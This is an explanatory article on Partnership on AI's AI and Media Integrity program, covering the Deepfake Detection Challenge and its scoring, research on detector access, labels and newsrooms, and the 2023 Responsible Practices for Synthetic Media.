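# Partnership on AI's AI and Media Integrity program and its synthetic media framework

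## The program's start and the Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2018 to 2020

Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit in which technology companies, news organizations, universities and civil society groups develop guidance on artificial intelligence. Since 2018, its AI and Media Integrity program has worked on how to detect, label and responsibly use images, audio and video that people make or alter with AI. The program is best known for its voluntary synthetic media framework, released in February 2023. Its first large project was the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), a contest held in 2019 and 2020. Facebook organized the contest and paid for most of it, and PAI had an oversight role.

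Synthetic media means images, audio or video generated or modified, usually with AI, and often realistic enough to pass as a recording. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A detector is software that examines a file and estimates whether it is synthetic. Provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from and how it changed. Detectors are attractive because they work without this record, but they can only give an estimate.

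The Facebook researchers who built the contest's data used "deepfake" more narrowly. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) applied the term only to face-swap videos made with a deep neural network. They called fakes made with ordinary editing software "cheapfakes", which the contest did not cover.

### PAI's founding, funding and independence

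Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded PAI in September 2016. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) described it on DeepMind's behalf as a forum for open discussion that would also develop best practices. Apple joined in 2017, and PAI has since grown to more than 120 partners, according to *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), an interview study of PAI's work on synthetic media. Claire Leibowicz runs PAI's media program, so the study is an insider's account.

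The large technology companies paid for PAI's first years with multi-year grants, and every for-profit partner still makes an annual contribution. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) shows that companies supplied 53% of revenue and philanthropy 47%. *Transparency and Governance* describes PAI's protections against undue influence. The main corporate gifts go to general operations, and a company cannot tie them to a particular program. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. The directors approve overall strategy but do not decide the substance of individual projects.

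Access Now, an international digital rights organization, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It wrote to PAI's leaders that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" there and had not seen PAI change member companies' attitude or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now was also campaigning for an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. PAI, whose members included companies that sold facial recognition, was unlikely ever to endorse such a ban.

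Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* that shifting industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programs for only two years. Lyons cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the DFDC as an example of incremental change. Leibowicz later responded differently to complaints about PAI's closeness to industry, saying that most partners are civil society organizations, public benefit groups pay no dues, and philanthropy provides a growing share of the funding.

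These replies do not fully answer the complaint. Access Now doubted that civil society's participation made any difference to the companies, and the number of civil society partners shows only that they take part. Lyons's example is more relevant but weak, because Facebook was organizing the contest itself and hardly needed persuading to take part. A civil society participant whom Leibowicz interviewed said that PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but that there was just enough distance, and that PAI knew it would lose its reason to exist if it did too much of industry's bidding.

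### The Steering Committee

The media work began in 2018 with an Expert Group that Facebook chaired jointly with WITNESS, a human rights organization that specializes in video. On September 5, 2019, Partnership on AI announced a more formal body, the AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee. Its purpose was to strengthen research on the detection of synthetic media and to coordinate the organizations that have to deal with it. The first members were:

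- the technology companies Facebook and Microsoft
- the news organizations BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times
- the nonprofits WITNESS, First Draft (which worked on misinformation) and XPRIZE (which runs prize contests)

Amazon had joined the committee by December 2019, and a later biography of Leibowicz at the USC Shoah Foundation also names Adobe as a member. Meedan, a technology nonprofit, joined some years later. Its list of current members included Google but no longer included First Draft or XPRIZE. By then the committee was meeting every two weeks.

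Leibowicz has worked at PAI since it began and oversees the committee, according to ISOJ's *Claire Leibowicz*, a speaker biography from a 2025 journalism conference. PAI's staff list gives her title as Head of AI and Media Integrity.

WITNESS brought the committee specific demands, which it published in *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs*. It wanted people outside the United States and Europe to be able to get and use the detectors. It also wanted the detectors to show the reasons for their results, since journalists have to explain their findings to skeptical audiences. And it wanted them to work on the files that fact-checkers receive, which are often only partly fake and have lost quality from being shared across social networks.

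### Who controlled the contest

The committee's first project was the DFDC. PAI announced that the committee and associated organizations would independently oversee the contest, including its governance and scoring. Three months later, in PAI's December 2019 post *On AI & Media Integrity*, Leibowicz (2019) described a more modest role, in which the committee guided governance and helped shape the scoring, the public leaderboard, the entry requirements and the terms of access to participants' models. Deciding on access was difficult because open models would help journalists and fact-checkers, but also anyone trying to make fakes that evade the models. Leibowicz did not name any rule that the committee had changed, so the extent of its influence is hard to judge.

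Facebook's role is much clearer. The company commissioned the footage, produced the fakes, assembled the test sets and published the results. Academics from several universities advised it on the data, and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, hosted the contest. Facebook's researchers also entered, but they were ineligible for the $1 million in prizes because the company was the organizer. Their final model had a run-time problem and was not ranked on the final leaderboard.

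Of WITNESS's three demands, realism most clearly influenced the design, since Facebook degraded many of the test videos in ways that resemble the effects of ordinary online sharing. The ranking used a single numerical score and gave no credit for explanations.

### Data and rules

The contest opened on December 11, 2019, with a training set of about 115,000 videos, and closed on March 31, 2020. *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), from Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), reports that 2,114 participants had submitted 35,109 models by then. Participants could follow their standing on a leaderboard based on a public test set, but the final ranking depended on 10,000 videos they never saw.

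Earlier deepfake datasets were small, and many used footage of people who had not agreed to it. Facebook instead paid 3,426 actors, who all agreed to have their faces manipulated, and filmed them indoors and outdoors without professional lighting. Because time and computing power were limited, only 960 of them appear in the finished dataset.

Most of the fakes came from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The version that hobbyists use for face swaps has one encoder and two decoders. The encoder learns what the faces of two people, A and B, have in common, such as pose and lighting, and each decoder learns to rebuild one person's face. To put B's face on A, the maker runs a video frame of A through the encoder and then through B's decoder, which produces B's features in A's pose. Each pair of people needs its own model, which takes roughly a day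 to train on one graphics processor. Facebook trained 6,683 such models, as well as other systems. Dolhansky and colleagues give the final composition as follows:

| Set | Ten-second clips | Share fake | Actors | Origin of the clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 83.9% | 486 | Facebook's footage |
| Public test | 4,000 | 50% | 214 | Facebook's footage |
| Hidden test | 10,000 | 50% | 260 | Half Facebook's footage, half videos from the internet |

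No actor appears in more than one set. Facebook also altered about 79% of the clips in the public test and in its own half of the hidden test by adding blur or noise, lowering the resolution, changing the frame rate, or overlaying text and images. The hidden test included some alterations that participants had not seen before, such as the dog and flower-crown filters used on social media. The training clips were not altered in these ways, so participants who wanted a robust detector had to alter them themselves.

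### Results

According to Facebook, the best model on the public test reached 82.56% accuracy. On the hidden test, Selim Seferbekov's model scored highest, at 65.18%, after ranking fourth on the public test. The other four prizewinners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public test. Random guessing would have scored about 50% on the hidden test, since half its videos were fake.

The organizers ranked models by log loss rather than accuracy. Log loss takes account of how confident a model is. For each video, a model assigns a probability that the video is fake. If *p* is the probability this gives to the correct answer, the penalty is −ln *p*. The log loss is the average penalty, so lower is better. The penalty is 0.105 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, but 4.6 if that probability is only 1%, so a few confident mistakes can ruin a score. A model that answers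 50% for every video scores 0.693. Seferbekov's model scored 0.428. About 40% of the submissions scored worse than 0.69, so they would have done about as well or better by answering 50% every time.

The winning score of 0.428 is an average of two very different results. The model scored 0.198 on clips from Facebook's own footage and 0.66 on videos from the internet, barely better than the constant answer. On the internet videos, the top detectors could still often rank a fake as more suspicious than a genuine video, but the probabilities they gave were poor. The best area under the curve (AUC) on those videos was 0.734. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

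The well-known 65.18% may not be the share of videos that the winning model classified correctly. The model's log loss was 0.42798, and e to the power −0.42798 is 0.6518. This may be a coincidence, but more likely Facebook derived the percentage from the log loss. In that case, the figure is a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the probabilities the model gave to the right answers. The company did not explain the calculation. The ranking and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar videos are valid either way, but the percentage is an unreliable basis for comparison with later detectors.

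Facebook called deepfake detection an unsolved problem and suggested considering context and provenance as well as the image itself. Some people who had worked with PAI on the contest reached a harsher conclusion. A person from a media organization told Leibowicz that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors" because adversaries can learn to evade them.

### PAI's six insights

PAI published its own report on the contest on March 12, 2020, the date in Partnership on AI's *AI and Media Integrity Steering Committee*. That was nineteen days before the contest closed and three months before the results, so the report's advice came from the work of designing a contest and owes nothing to the scores. PAI introduced it in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* as six insights with recommendations. Going by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), they come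 to roughly this:

1. Detection is one aid among several. A video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that spread in 2019 made her seem drunk, and all its makers had done was slow it down. A false caption under a genuine video can mislead just as well, and plenty of synthetic video is harmless. Automated detectors therefore serve best to pick out items for people to review, alongside the methods that fact-checkers already use.
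2. Journalists, fact-checkers and others outside the largest companies need detectors too. The tools have to be easy to use and fit into existing work, since these groups often cannot build their own.
3. Data and scoring should resemble the real world. Datasets need variety in people and settings, and scoring rules should discourage gaming and allow for the fact that genuine videos vastly outnumber fakes.
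4. Developers should release detectors with care. PAI suggested publishing the research at once and giving the code immediately to selected parties, with open release 6 to 12 months later, so that defenders get a head start. Teams should also attack one another's detectors to find weaknesses, and contests should recur often.
5. People from different fields should have a say early, while the dataset and rules are still open to change. This costs time and money, and organizers should budget for it. Some of the prize money could reward good interfaces and explanations, such as a box drawn around the manipulated part of a picture.
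6. Such collaboration depends on trust, which grows over long periods of working together. PAI advised participants to agree on goals and deliverables at the start and to read the papers before meetings.

The DFDC followed this advice only in part. Facebook asked researchers at Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich to try to fool the winning models before release, much as the fourth point recommends. But in June 2020, about ten weeks after the contest closed and well short of the recommended six months, the company was already helping winners publish their code, and the dataset paper pointed readers to the winners' online repositories. PAI later studied the conflict between sharing a detector and keeping it effective.

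### Rare fakes and false alarms

The third insight, about realistic scoring, matters because contest scores don't show how often a detector's flags would be wrong on a platform where fakes are rare. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos, and a platform receives a million videos, of which 1 in 1,000 is fake. The detector would flag 800 of the 1,000 fakes and 99,900 of the 999,000 genuine videos. Less than 1% of its 100,700 flags would be correct.

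In a test with 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine videos, the same detector flags 800 fakes and 100 genuine videos, so 89% of its flags are right. That percentage is higher than in the previous case only because fakes make up a larger share of the videos.

Facebook's researchers knew this. Dolhansky and colleagues thought that real deepfakes might make up less than one in a million videos, and they proposed a "weighted precision" to correct for it:

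wP = TP / (TP + α · FP)

Here TP is the number of fakes the detector correctly flags in a test, FP is the number of genuine videos it wrongly flags, and α is how many times larger the ratio of genuine to fake videos is in ordinary traffic than in the test. For the invented detector, α is 999 and the formula gives 800 / (800 + 99,900), again under 1%. When the researchers applied a weight of only 100 to the contest's entries, precision fell steeply. They still ranked the models by log loss, reasoning that the weighted figure is tiny and noisy and that a contest only needs to rank entrants. That is reasonable for a contest, but log loss doesn't measure what a newsroom or platform most needs to know, which is the share of flagged videos that would be fake in ordinary traffic.

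### Detection since the contest

The DFDC scores are now out of date, because both detectors and generators have improved. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with 337 participants that used still images of faces, many deliberately degraded. The winning team reached an AUC of 0.917 on a private test set. Another team, which had narrowly led on the public test with 0.923, fell to 0.869 on the private one, a milder case of what happened in the DFDC in 2020. A sister contest covered AI-generated images in general and drew more than 500 participants. Its organizers concluded in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) that performance had improved substantially but the problem was not yet solved.

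The closest successor to the Deepfake Detection Challenge for video is the 2025 SAFE challenge, whose organizers cite PAI's 2020 report among the influences on their design. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues describe the results in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*. They tested detectors on synthetic videos from 13 recent generators and genuine videos from 21 sources, all hidden from the entrants. The best entry had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on synthetic and on genuine videos) of 0.86, which dropped to 0.74 after common processing such as compression and resizing. Filming a screen with another camera lowered the average AUC of the top five teams to 0.62.

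On unprocessed videos, the winner caught 84% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine videos, close to the rates of the hypothetical detector above. If 1 video in 1,000 is fake, a detector that catches 80% of fakes can wrongly flag only about 0.08% of genuine videos if half of its flags are to be right. Trapeznikov and colleagues found no entry that could operate at a false alarm rate below 1%.

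## Research on detectors, labels and newsrooms, 2020 to 2023

### What journalists and fact-checkers needed

In May 2020, after the Deepfake Detection Challenge had closed but before Facebook announced the results, PAI held a series of workshops for people who would have to use detectors. About 40 took part, from journalism, fact-checking, human rights work, technology companies, media forensics and research on misinformation. Leibowicz, Stray and Saltz (2020) wrote up the discussions that July in *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*. Their post lists the participants' main concerns but not how many people shared each one, so it is better evidence of what was missing than of which gaps mattered most.

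PAI had meant to discuss how to build and coordinate detectors. Much of what the participants wanted was something else:

- They wanted a reverse search for video. Fact-checkers can look up earlier copies of a still image, but they had no comparable service for video that covered the large platforms. An earlier copy often shows exactly what someone changed, and participants considered a verified original the one kind of explanation that is clearly useful to everyone.
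- They wanted a shared database of manipulated media that fact-checkers had already examined. Each organization kept its own records and used its own ratings. The authors warned that people who make fakes could also learn from such a database.
- They needed results they could interpret. Detectors usually give probabilities, sometimes a different one for each frame, and two detectors may disagree about the same file.
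- They wanted training. Several participants said that journalists often do not think verifying media is their job. Reuters and Facebook already offered an online course in 16 languages, but it did not teach people to interpret a detector's output.

Participants also asked for a standard way to add new detectors to existing tools, because they expected each detector to have a short useful life. Nobody had yet agreed on who the likely adversaries were or whom they threatened most, which made it hard to decide who should have access to detectors.

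Tools alone would not be enough, mainly because journalists need to find out whether a post misleads people, and knowing whether someone has altered a file does not settle that. PAI had already made this argument in its report on the contest. The argument doesn't depend on how accurate detectors are, so it still holds now that they have improved. Journalists at the workshops also worried about manipulations other than face swaps. For example, if someone changed the weather in a video of a troop deployment, viewers might think the deployment happened at a different time.

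Leibowicz and colleagues suggested that a neutral third party such as PAI could decide who gets access to detectors. But companies that build detectors also fund PAI, so people outside those companies might not have accepted it as neutral.

### The detection dilemma

PAI examined access more closely in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021). The dilemma is that the more accessible detection becomes, the more easily people can get around it. The paper draws on three one-hour workshops with ten experts, who also had three weeks to comment on the initial ideas. Three worked in research and development at global media organizations, three in product management or content policy at large technology companies, and two were machine learning researchers. The other two specialized in human rights and the global threats from synthetic media.

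The authors described six situations in which people use detectors, from the one that exposes a detector least to the one that exposes it most:

| What needs checking | Who checks it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Media that could alter millions of lives | Leading forensics experts | Extremely detailed examination, perhaps with custom tools |
| A suspicious item | Journalists, online investigators, police | Close human examination with standard tools |
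| A suspected disinformation campaign | Researchers and platforms' threat analysts | Software checks many items, then people review the results |
| Posts that users have flagged | Platforms | Automated checks |
| Everything on a platform | Platforms | Automated checks |
| Whatever a member of the public submits | Anyone, including non-specialist journalists | A tool that gives a result for non-experts |

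Adversaries also differ in skill. The most capable can do original research and build systems from scratch. Others can adapt existing models and assemble their own tools, while the least skilled depend entirely on apps and websites. The paper uses a similar scale for skill at avoiding detection. What people at each level can do changes as published research gradually reaches consumer software. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a researcher publishes code to help make systems more secure, a student adds it to a free video editor, and a school bully who could never have written it can then use it.

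The developer of a detector can choose among five levels of exposure:

1. Publish the trained model, so that anyone can run and study it.
2. Let anyone submit files to the detector, with almost no limit on the number.
3. Publish the design but keep back the weights, the numerical settings that the model learned in training.
4. Offer the detector only to approved users, perhaps with a limit on how often they can use it.
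5. Keep it within one organization and do not disclose that it exists.

According to the paper, determined adversaries can eventually defeat a detector at either of the first two levels of access. If the weights are withheld, only people with considerable expertise, data and computing power can rebuild the detector. Approved users can share results without greatly weakening it, although someone may steal their login details. A secret detector is the safest, but outsiders can't use it, and it still performs poorly on kinds of fakes that were not in its training data.

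Newsrooms and platforms need different things from this list. A newsroom with one suspicious video can have an experienced person weigh the detector's result against other evidence. It needs few checks, so restricted access can work well if somebody grants it. A platform may run a detector billions of times and cannot have a person examine every post. If it labels or removes a fake immediately, it shows the uploader what it can detect. Delaying the response reveals less, but the fake stays up unlabeled for longer. If the platform uses the results only for overall statistics, it reveals nothing, but the fake stays up without a label indefinitely.

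Newsrooms and platforms therefore need different rules for access to detectors. Limiting a detector to a few approved users would protect it for newsrooms but make it useless for labeling posts across a platform. Running the same detector on every upload would give makers of fakes more chances to learn how to evade it, leaving it less effective for experts who might need it in a national emergency. Newsrooms face this risk to a lesser degree, since publicly identifying a fake tells its maker that someone can detect it. The paper concluded that no single approach was best.

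"The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" recommended a compromise. A small group of trusted users would have the strongest detectors and use them sparingly, while organizations such as First Draft would vet journalists and others for access to weaker versions. The more harm an item might do, the stronger the detector used to examine it. But poorer countries might have no organization to do the vetting, which would leave WITNESS's demand for wider access unmet. The paper acknowledged this problem but did not solve it.

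They also proposed that consumer tools add hidden signatures or watermarks to the media they make, since a deliberate signal is much easier to find than an accidental flaw. This would not stop a capable government, but it would catch many casual users. PAI later included such signals in its synthetic media framework.

Leibowicz and colleagues relied on expert judgment and did not measure how quickly a detector loses its value at each level of exposure. A published model is plausibly easier to defeat than a restricted one. The size of that difference matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to share a model, but the paper does not estimate it.

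### Twelve principles for labels

A platform that will not explain how it identified a fake also gives the public less reason to believe it. Meanwhile, PAI and First Draft were jointly studying how people respond to labels. Leibowicz and First Draft's Claire Wardle led the project, and the two organizations created a research fellowship for Emily Saltz, who had worked on The New York Times's News Provenance Project. In *Partnership on AI & First Draft begin investigating labels for manipulated media*, Leibowicz and Wardle wrote that they would review existing labels, develop new ones and test them with audiences.

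The first result was a set of 12 principles for designers at social media platforms, which came out in June 2020 according to Partnership on AI's *Taking a Methodical Approach to Best Practices*. Saltz, Shane and colleagues presented them in *It matters how platforms label manipulated media*, drawing on hundreds of studies, interviews with industry experts and their own research. By "manipulated media" they meant any image or video that could mislead and cause harm because someone had edited it or changed its context, with or without AI. Partnership on AI listed the principles one after another, but they serve five main purposes:

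| Purpose | Principles, with PAI's numbers |
|---|---|
| Get the right amount of attention | Don't draw unnecessary attention to the falsehood (1); make the label noticeable and easy to understand (2) |
| Help people judge for themselves | Encourage reflection and skepticism (3); let people look up more detail (4); explain how the manipulation works (11) |
| Replace the false account | Repeat the facts, not the falsehood (6); show accurate images of the event (10) |
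| Earn trust | Avoid confrontational language (7); use sources that the person trusts (8); admit the label's limits and allow appeals (9) |
| Make labels work as a system | Label consistently (5); adapt labels to each use and measure their effects (12) |

Some of these principles conflict. A prominent label may lead people to notice a false claim they would otherwise have scrolled past, so PAI suggested highlighting the label only when someone lingers on the post. A label should also mean the same thing on every platform, but a design for people searching YouTube may not suit people scrolling through TikTok.

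The fifth principle addresses what researchers call the implied truth effect. If a platform labels some false posts, people may assume that unlabeled posts are accurate. Fact-checkers can't examine every post, so even perfectly accurate labels could make unlabeled falsehoods more believable. PAI called this perhaps the most profound challenge for labeling and suggested testing the effect of marking all remaining posts "unchecked".

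PAI acknowledged that much of the research behind the principles took place in artificial settings and that some findings were more robust than others. For instance, the advice to avoid confrontational language is partly meant to prevent a "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens a false belief. PAI described the research on this effect as mixed and the effect itself as rare.

### How people felt about labels

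For *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms*, Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle (2020) interviewed 15 Americans for an hour each, showing them a doctored photo of a shark on a highway with labels from Instagram, Reddit and Twitter. Another 23 people kept a diary for 11 days, recording images and videos that provoked a strong reaction or carried a label. The researchers chose people who said they used at least one news source with a poor record for accuracy, because they wanted participants who were likely to see misinformation.

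Eight interviewees thought platforms had a responsibility to identify what was false, while seven saw labels as judgmental or paternalistic. Some especially disliked overlays, which cover an image until the user clicks through, and called them censorship. Interviewees also remembered mistaken labels. One woman had shared a false post to show her friends why they should check facts, and Facebook labeled it anyway. She said that a label "makes you look like an idiot", and she deleted the post.

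When asked which tactics did the most harm, 13 of the 23 participants mentioned cropping and 9 mentioned deepfakes or photoshopped images. But the problems they recorded in their diaries more often involved genuine media in a misleading context, or media they believed was accurate but that others had dismissed as false. Only 14 of the 121 diary entries included a label, 13 of them from Facebook or Instagram.

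The seven hostile interviewees and the diary entries cannot show how common these attitudes are, because the samples were small and the researchers had deliberately chosen an unusual group. They therefore surveyed 1,207 Americans in March 2021, and Saltz, Barari and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood*. Wardle was again a coauthor. The researchers drew the respondents from an opt-in online panel and matched them to the population by gender, age and income.

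Of the respondents, 49% said they had seen a label about a post's credibility since the 2020 presidential election. About 40% believed that platforms checked most or all content for accuracy, and 17.5% were unsure. Democrats were much more favorable than Republicans to labeling posts, removing them and reducing their reach. The gap in overall support was roughly one standard deviation, which is large by social science standards. Among strong Republicans, 59% blamed biased judgment for inappropriate labels, as did 43% of strong Democrats.

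Support for labels also varied within each party. It was higher among people who trusted public institutions and among people who had seen labels they considered appropriate. These are correlations, and people who already like labels may be more inclined to judge a particular label appropriate.

The survey found the same division and suspicion of bias as the interviews, but among many more people. Some interviewees had thought that an algorithm would be fairer than human fact-checkers, but survey respondents' approval varied only slightly across the people and systems that might make decisions. Independent fact-checkers and credentialed experts had the highest approval in both parties, and elected officials had the lowest.

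Neither study measured whether labels work. A person may resent a label and still believe or share the post less. Saltz and colleagues made this distinction and argued that platforms should keep using a measure that reduces harm even if some of the public dislikes it. Later evidence partly supports their argument. *A Systematic Review Of COVID-19 Misinformation Interventions* (Smith, Chen and colleagues, including Wardle, 2023) examined 50 papers and found evidence in favor of both warning labels and overlays. Some of PAI's interviewees had found overlays the most offensive design.

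Labels on AI-generated media raise a further difficulty, because media made with AI is not necessarily false. PAI's studies mostly concerned fact-checks and other warnings about misleading posts. Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz's *From deepfakes to TikTok filters* (2021) cited a realistic deepfake of Tom Cruise that its maker had posted under the name "deeptomcruise", which identified it as a deepfake without calling it misinformation. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the possibility of an "implied un-manipulated effect", in which people assume unlabeled media has not been manipulated.

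*Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), a study of warning labels for AI-generated posts, cites experiments in which misinformation labels reduced people's belief in false posts or their willingness to share them. Researchers had suggested that AI labels might have similar effects, but in 2025 they were still calling for studies to find out. The experiments also don't test PAI's findings about partisanship and resentment, and it would be risky to apply a 2021 opinion survey about fact-checking to AI labels now.

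### AI tools in local newsrooms

PAI's work with local newsrooms covered AI tools of every kind, from transcription software to automated writers. It began in May 2021 with a grant from the Knight Foundation, a major funder of journalism. In June 2022, PAI published *5 Recommendations for Ethical AI in Local News*, which recommended that newsrooms have clear goals for a tool, apply their existing editorial standards to it, be open about its use and keep staff in charge of it. For instance, a recommendation system that aims only for engagement might win subscribers but encourage too much crime coverage, so an editor should keep watching what it selects. The fifth recommendation was for distribution platforms to build journalistic values into their own systems.

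PAI then compiled a database of more than 70 tools and appointed a separate nine-member committee for local news, with members from the Associated Press, Gannett, McClatchy and the Richland Source, among others. It asked for public comments on a draft guide in August 2023, as Partnership on AI's *PAI Seeks Public Comment on the AI Procurement and Use Guidebook* explains, and released the final version, *AI Adoption for Newsrooms*, on November 14. The guide is mainly for newsrooms that are thinking of buying a tool, though PAI also meant it for those that already have one or want to build their own. Its ten steps are:

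1. Decide what the newsroom wants a tool to achieve.
2. Map how the newsroom produces news and where a tool might fit. If the real problem is organizational, deal with that first.
3. Choose a category of tool and learn its risks. PAI's categories are finding leads, creating content, engaging audiences, distributing stories and analyzing data.
4. Set benchmarks for the tool's performance.
5. Make a shortlist of three to five tools and interview their developers.
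6. Select one or two to buy.
7. Write down the likely benefits and drawbacks. If no tool meets the newsroom's needs by this point, don't adopt one yet.
8. Prepare the newsroom to use the tool after buying it.
9. Understand the tool's life cycle.
10. Decide when to retire it.

The advice to stop at step 2 or step 7 is among the most useful parts, since a small newsroom may feel it has to buy something after weeks of research. PAI argued that losing that time would probably do less harm than adopting a bad tool. The guide doesn't cover data collection and management or AI's effects on jobs and morale, although PAI said that newsrooms must consider the effects on their staff for adoption to succeed.

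There is little evidence about whether newsrooms use the guide. PAI's introduction to it includes no user numbers and no example of a newsroom that has followed the ten steps. When Columbia Journalism Review asked people how they had developed their AI policies, several recommended a starter kit from Poynter, a journalism institute, and others had turned to the Associated Press, the Society of Professional Journalists or the American Journalism Project. A newsroom could still have used PAI's guide to choose a tool, which is a different task from writing a policy. Newsrooms still needed advice on buying tools. CNTI (2026), a research center on news and technology, found that few newsroom policies clearly explained when it was appropriate to rely on tools from outside companies.

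## The Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media, 2023

In 2022, PAI shifted its focus from detectors and labels to the organizations that make and publish synthetic media. On February 27, 2023, it released the resulting Framework, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a set of 20 voluntary recommendations.

### Drafting

PAI announced the project as a "code of conduct" in *PAI Developing Ethical Guidelines for Synthetic Media*, with WITNESS, Adobe and Microsoft in leading roles. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, chaired PAI's board at the time. PAI drafted the Framework from January 2022 to January 2023, according to the FAQ on the Framework's website. A working group separate from the Steering Committee met every two weeks. *PAI Seeks Public Comment on the Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022) reports that by the summer PAI had also held seven larger meetings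 and more than 25 sessions with individual stakeholders. The public had until September 9 to comment on a draft.

PAI says that more than 100 stakeholders gave feedback and more than 50 organizations helped refine the text. But PAI decided the final wording, calling itself "the primary arbiter of the Framework's language". It deliberately limited the role of policymakers. In *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, an interview with the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes provenance technology, Leibowicz later explained that PAI had wanted to get ahead of regulation without replacing it.

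WITNESS took part from the start and drew on workshops it had held in Brazil, sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and the United States. It mainly argued that audiences cannot be expected to recognize realistic synthetic media without help, and that toolmakers and distributors must share responsibility with creators. WITNESS (2023) later made a similar argument to the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

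The Framework does divide responsibility in this way, but it is hard to tell how much WITNESS influenced that, since PAI's first announcement already mentioned the same three roles. The Framework also links to *Just Joking*, a report on satire and deepfakes by WITNESS and MIT. WITNESS also wanted organizations to assess how people might abuse a disclosure method, particularly against vulnerable groups, before introducing it. None of the 20 practices includes such an assessment or mentions human rights. WITNESS welcomed the Framework as one step and said that laws and other means of enforcement were still necessary.

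### Definition and scope

The Framework formally defines synthetic media as "visual, auditory, or multimodal content that has been generated or modified". The draft *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022) included text and made realism part of the definition. In the final version, realism and the use of AI are only typical features. Read literally, the definition covers the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi and many ordinary edited photographs.

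PAI intended a narrower scope, focused on highly realistic images, audio and video. It noted, though, that what seems realistic depends on the audience, and that a crude fake sexual image of a real person can still do harm. It thought the guidance might also be useful for synthetic text. Copyright, the future of work and generative AI in general were outside the scope.

### Shared practices and the list of harms

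The first three practices apply to everyone:

1. Collaborate on research, technical solutions, media literacy and policy proposals to counter harmful uses.
2. Study which uses are responsible and which are harmful, and share best practices.
3. Pursue "reasonable mitigation strategies" when people use synthetic media to cause harm.

PAI says synthetic media may be used responsibly for entertainment, art, satire, education and research. It also lists techniques that can serve good or bad ends, such as inventing a realistic person, showing an event that never happened, or removing something from a genuine recording. PAI does not rule out any of these techniques, because a film studio and a propagandist might use the same one.

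An appendix lists 14 kinds of harm, including fraud, impersonation, extortion, harassment, defamation, child exploitation, sexual content made without consent, voter deception, market manipulation, incitement to violence, and the mass creation of fake identities to simulate public opinion.

The list covers what people do with synthetic media, and critics noted that it omits harms that arise from the models themselves. Ilke Demir, a researcher at Intel, told MIT Technology Review (2023) that a model that always generates white people also does harm. Daniel Leufer of Access Now objected that nothing in the guidelines would keep toxic material out of training data. The Framework does discuss training data, but mainly as a place to put signals that make the output traceable.

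### Builders

Builders include commercial toolmakers, open-source developers, academic researchers, social media platforms and app stores. PAI asks them to:

4. Tell users what their tools can do, where they fall short and what risks synthetic media carries.
5. "Take steps" to give creators and distributors ways to disclose synthetic media.
6. Make "best efforts" to include machine-readable signals of origin when they write code, assemble datasets, train models and build software.
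7. Support research on what data organizations should share in future, with regard for privacy.
8. Work on technology whose output is as detectable as possible "without stifling innovation in photorealism", and on durable signals that are open source and widely available.
9. Publish a policy on ethical use, with restrictions that they seek to enforce.

The wide availability that practice 8 favors is in tension with PAI's own work on the detection dilemma. The dilemma also affects watermarks. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), warned that attackers could exploit a public watermark detector, and called for safeguards such as multiple watermarks or unique keys before anyone releases such a detector.

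### Creators and consent

Creators range from large studios to hobbyists, and include people who commission synthetic media. Under Practice 10, they should be open about how they obtained consent from the people they depict, how they think about ethical use, and the capabilities and risks of synthetic content. Under Practice 11, they should disclose synthetic elements, especially when not knowing about them would change how people perceive the content.

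The consent provision has an exception for "reasonable artistic, satirical, or expressive ends". Some exception makes sense, since satirists can hardly ask politicians for permission to mock them. But nearly all media is expressive in some way, and PAI does not define "reasonable". The exception applies only to consent, so a satirist should still disclose that a video is synthetic. WITNESS has encouraged artists to treat disclosure as a creative opportunity.

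### Publishers and platforms

PAI separates distributors into "active" channels, such as broadcasters, which mostly choose or produce what they show, and "passive" channels, such as social networks, which mostly host other people's posts.

| Applies to | Practices, with PAI's numbers |
|---|---|
| Both | Disclose synthetic content from others when they "confidently detect" it (12); publish a policy on synthetic media and seek to enforce it (13) |
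| Publishers | Make prompt adjustments after unknowingly distributing harmful synthetic content (14); label and explain synthetic media so clearly that no reasonable person could think it genuine (15); work toward recording the provenance of all their media (16); ensure that the creator and the people depicted have consented to distribution (17) |
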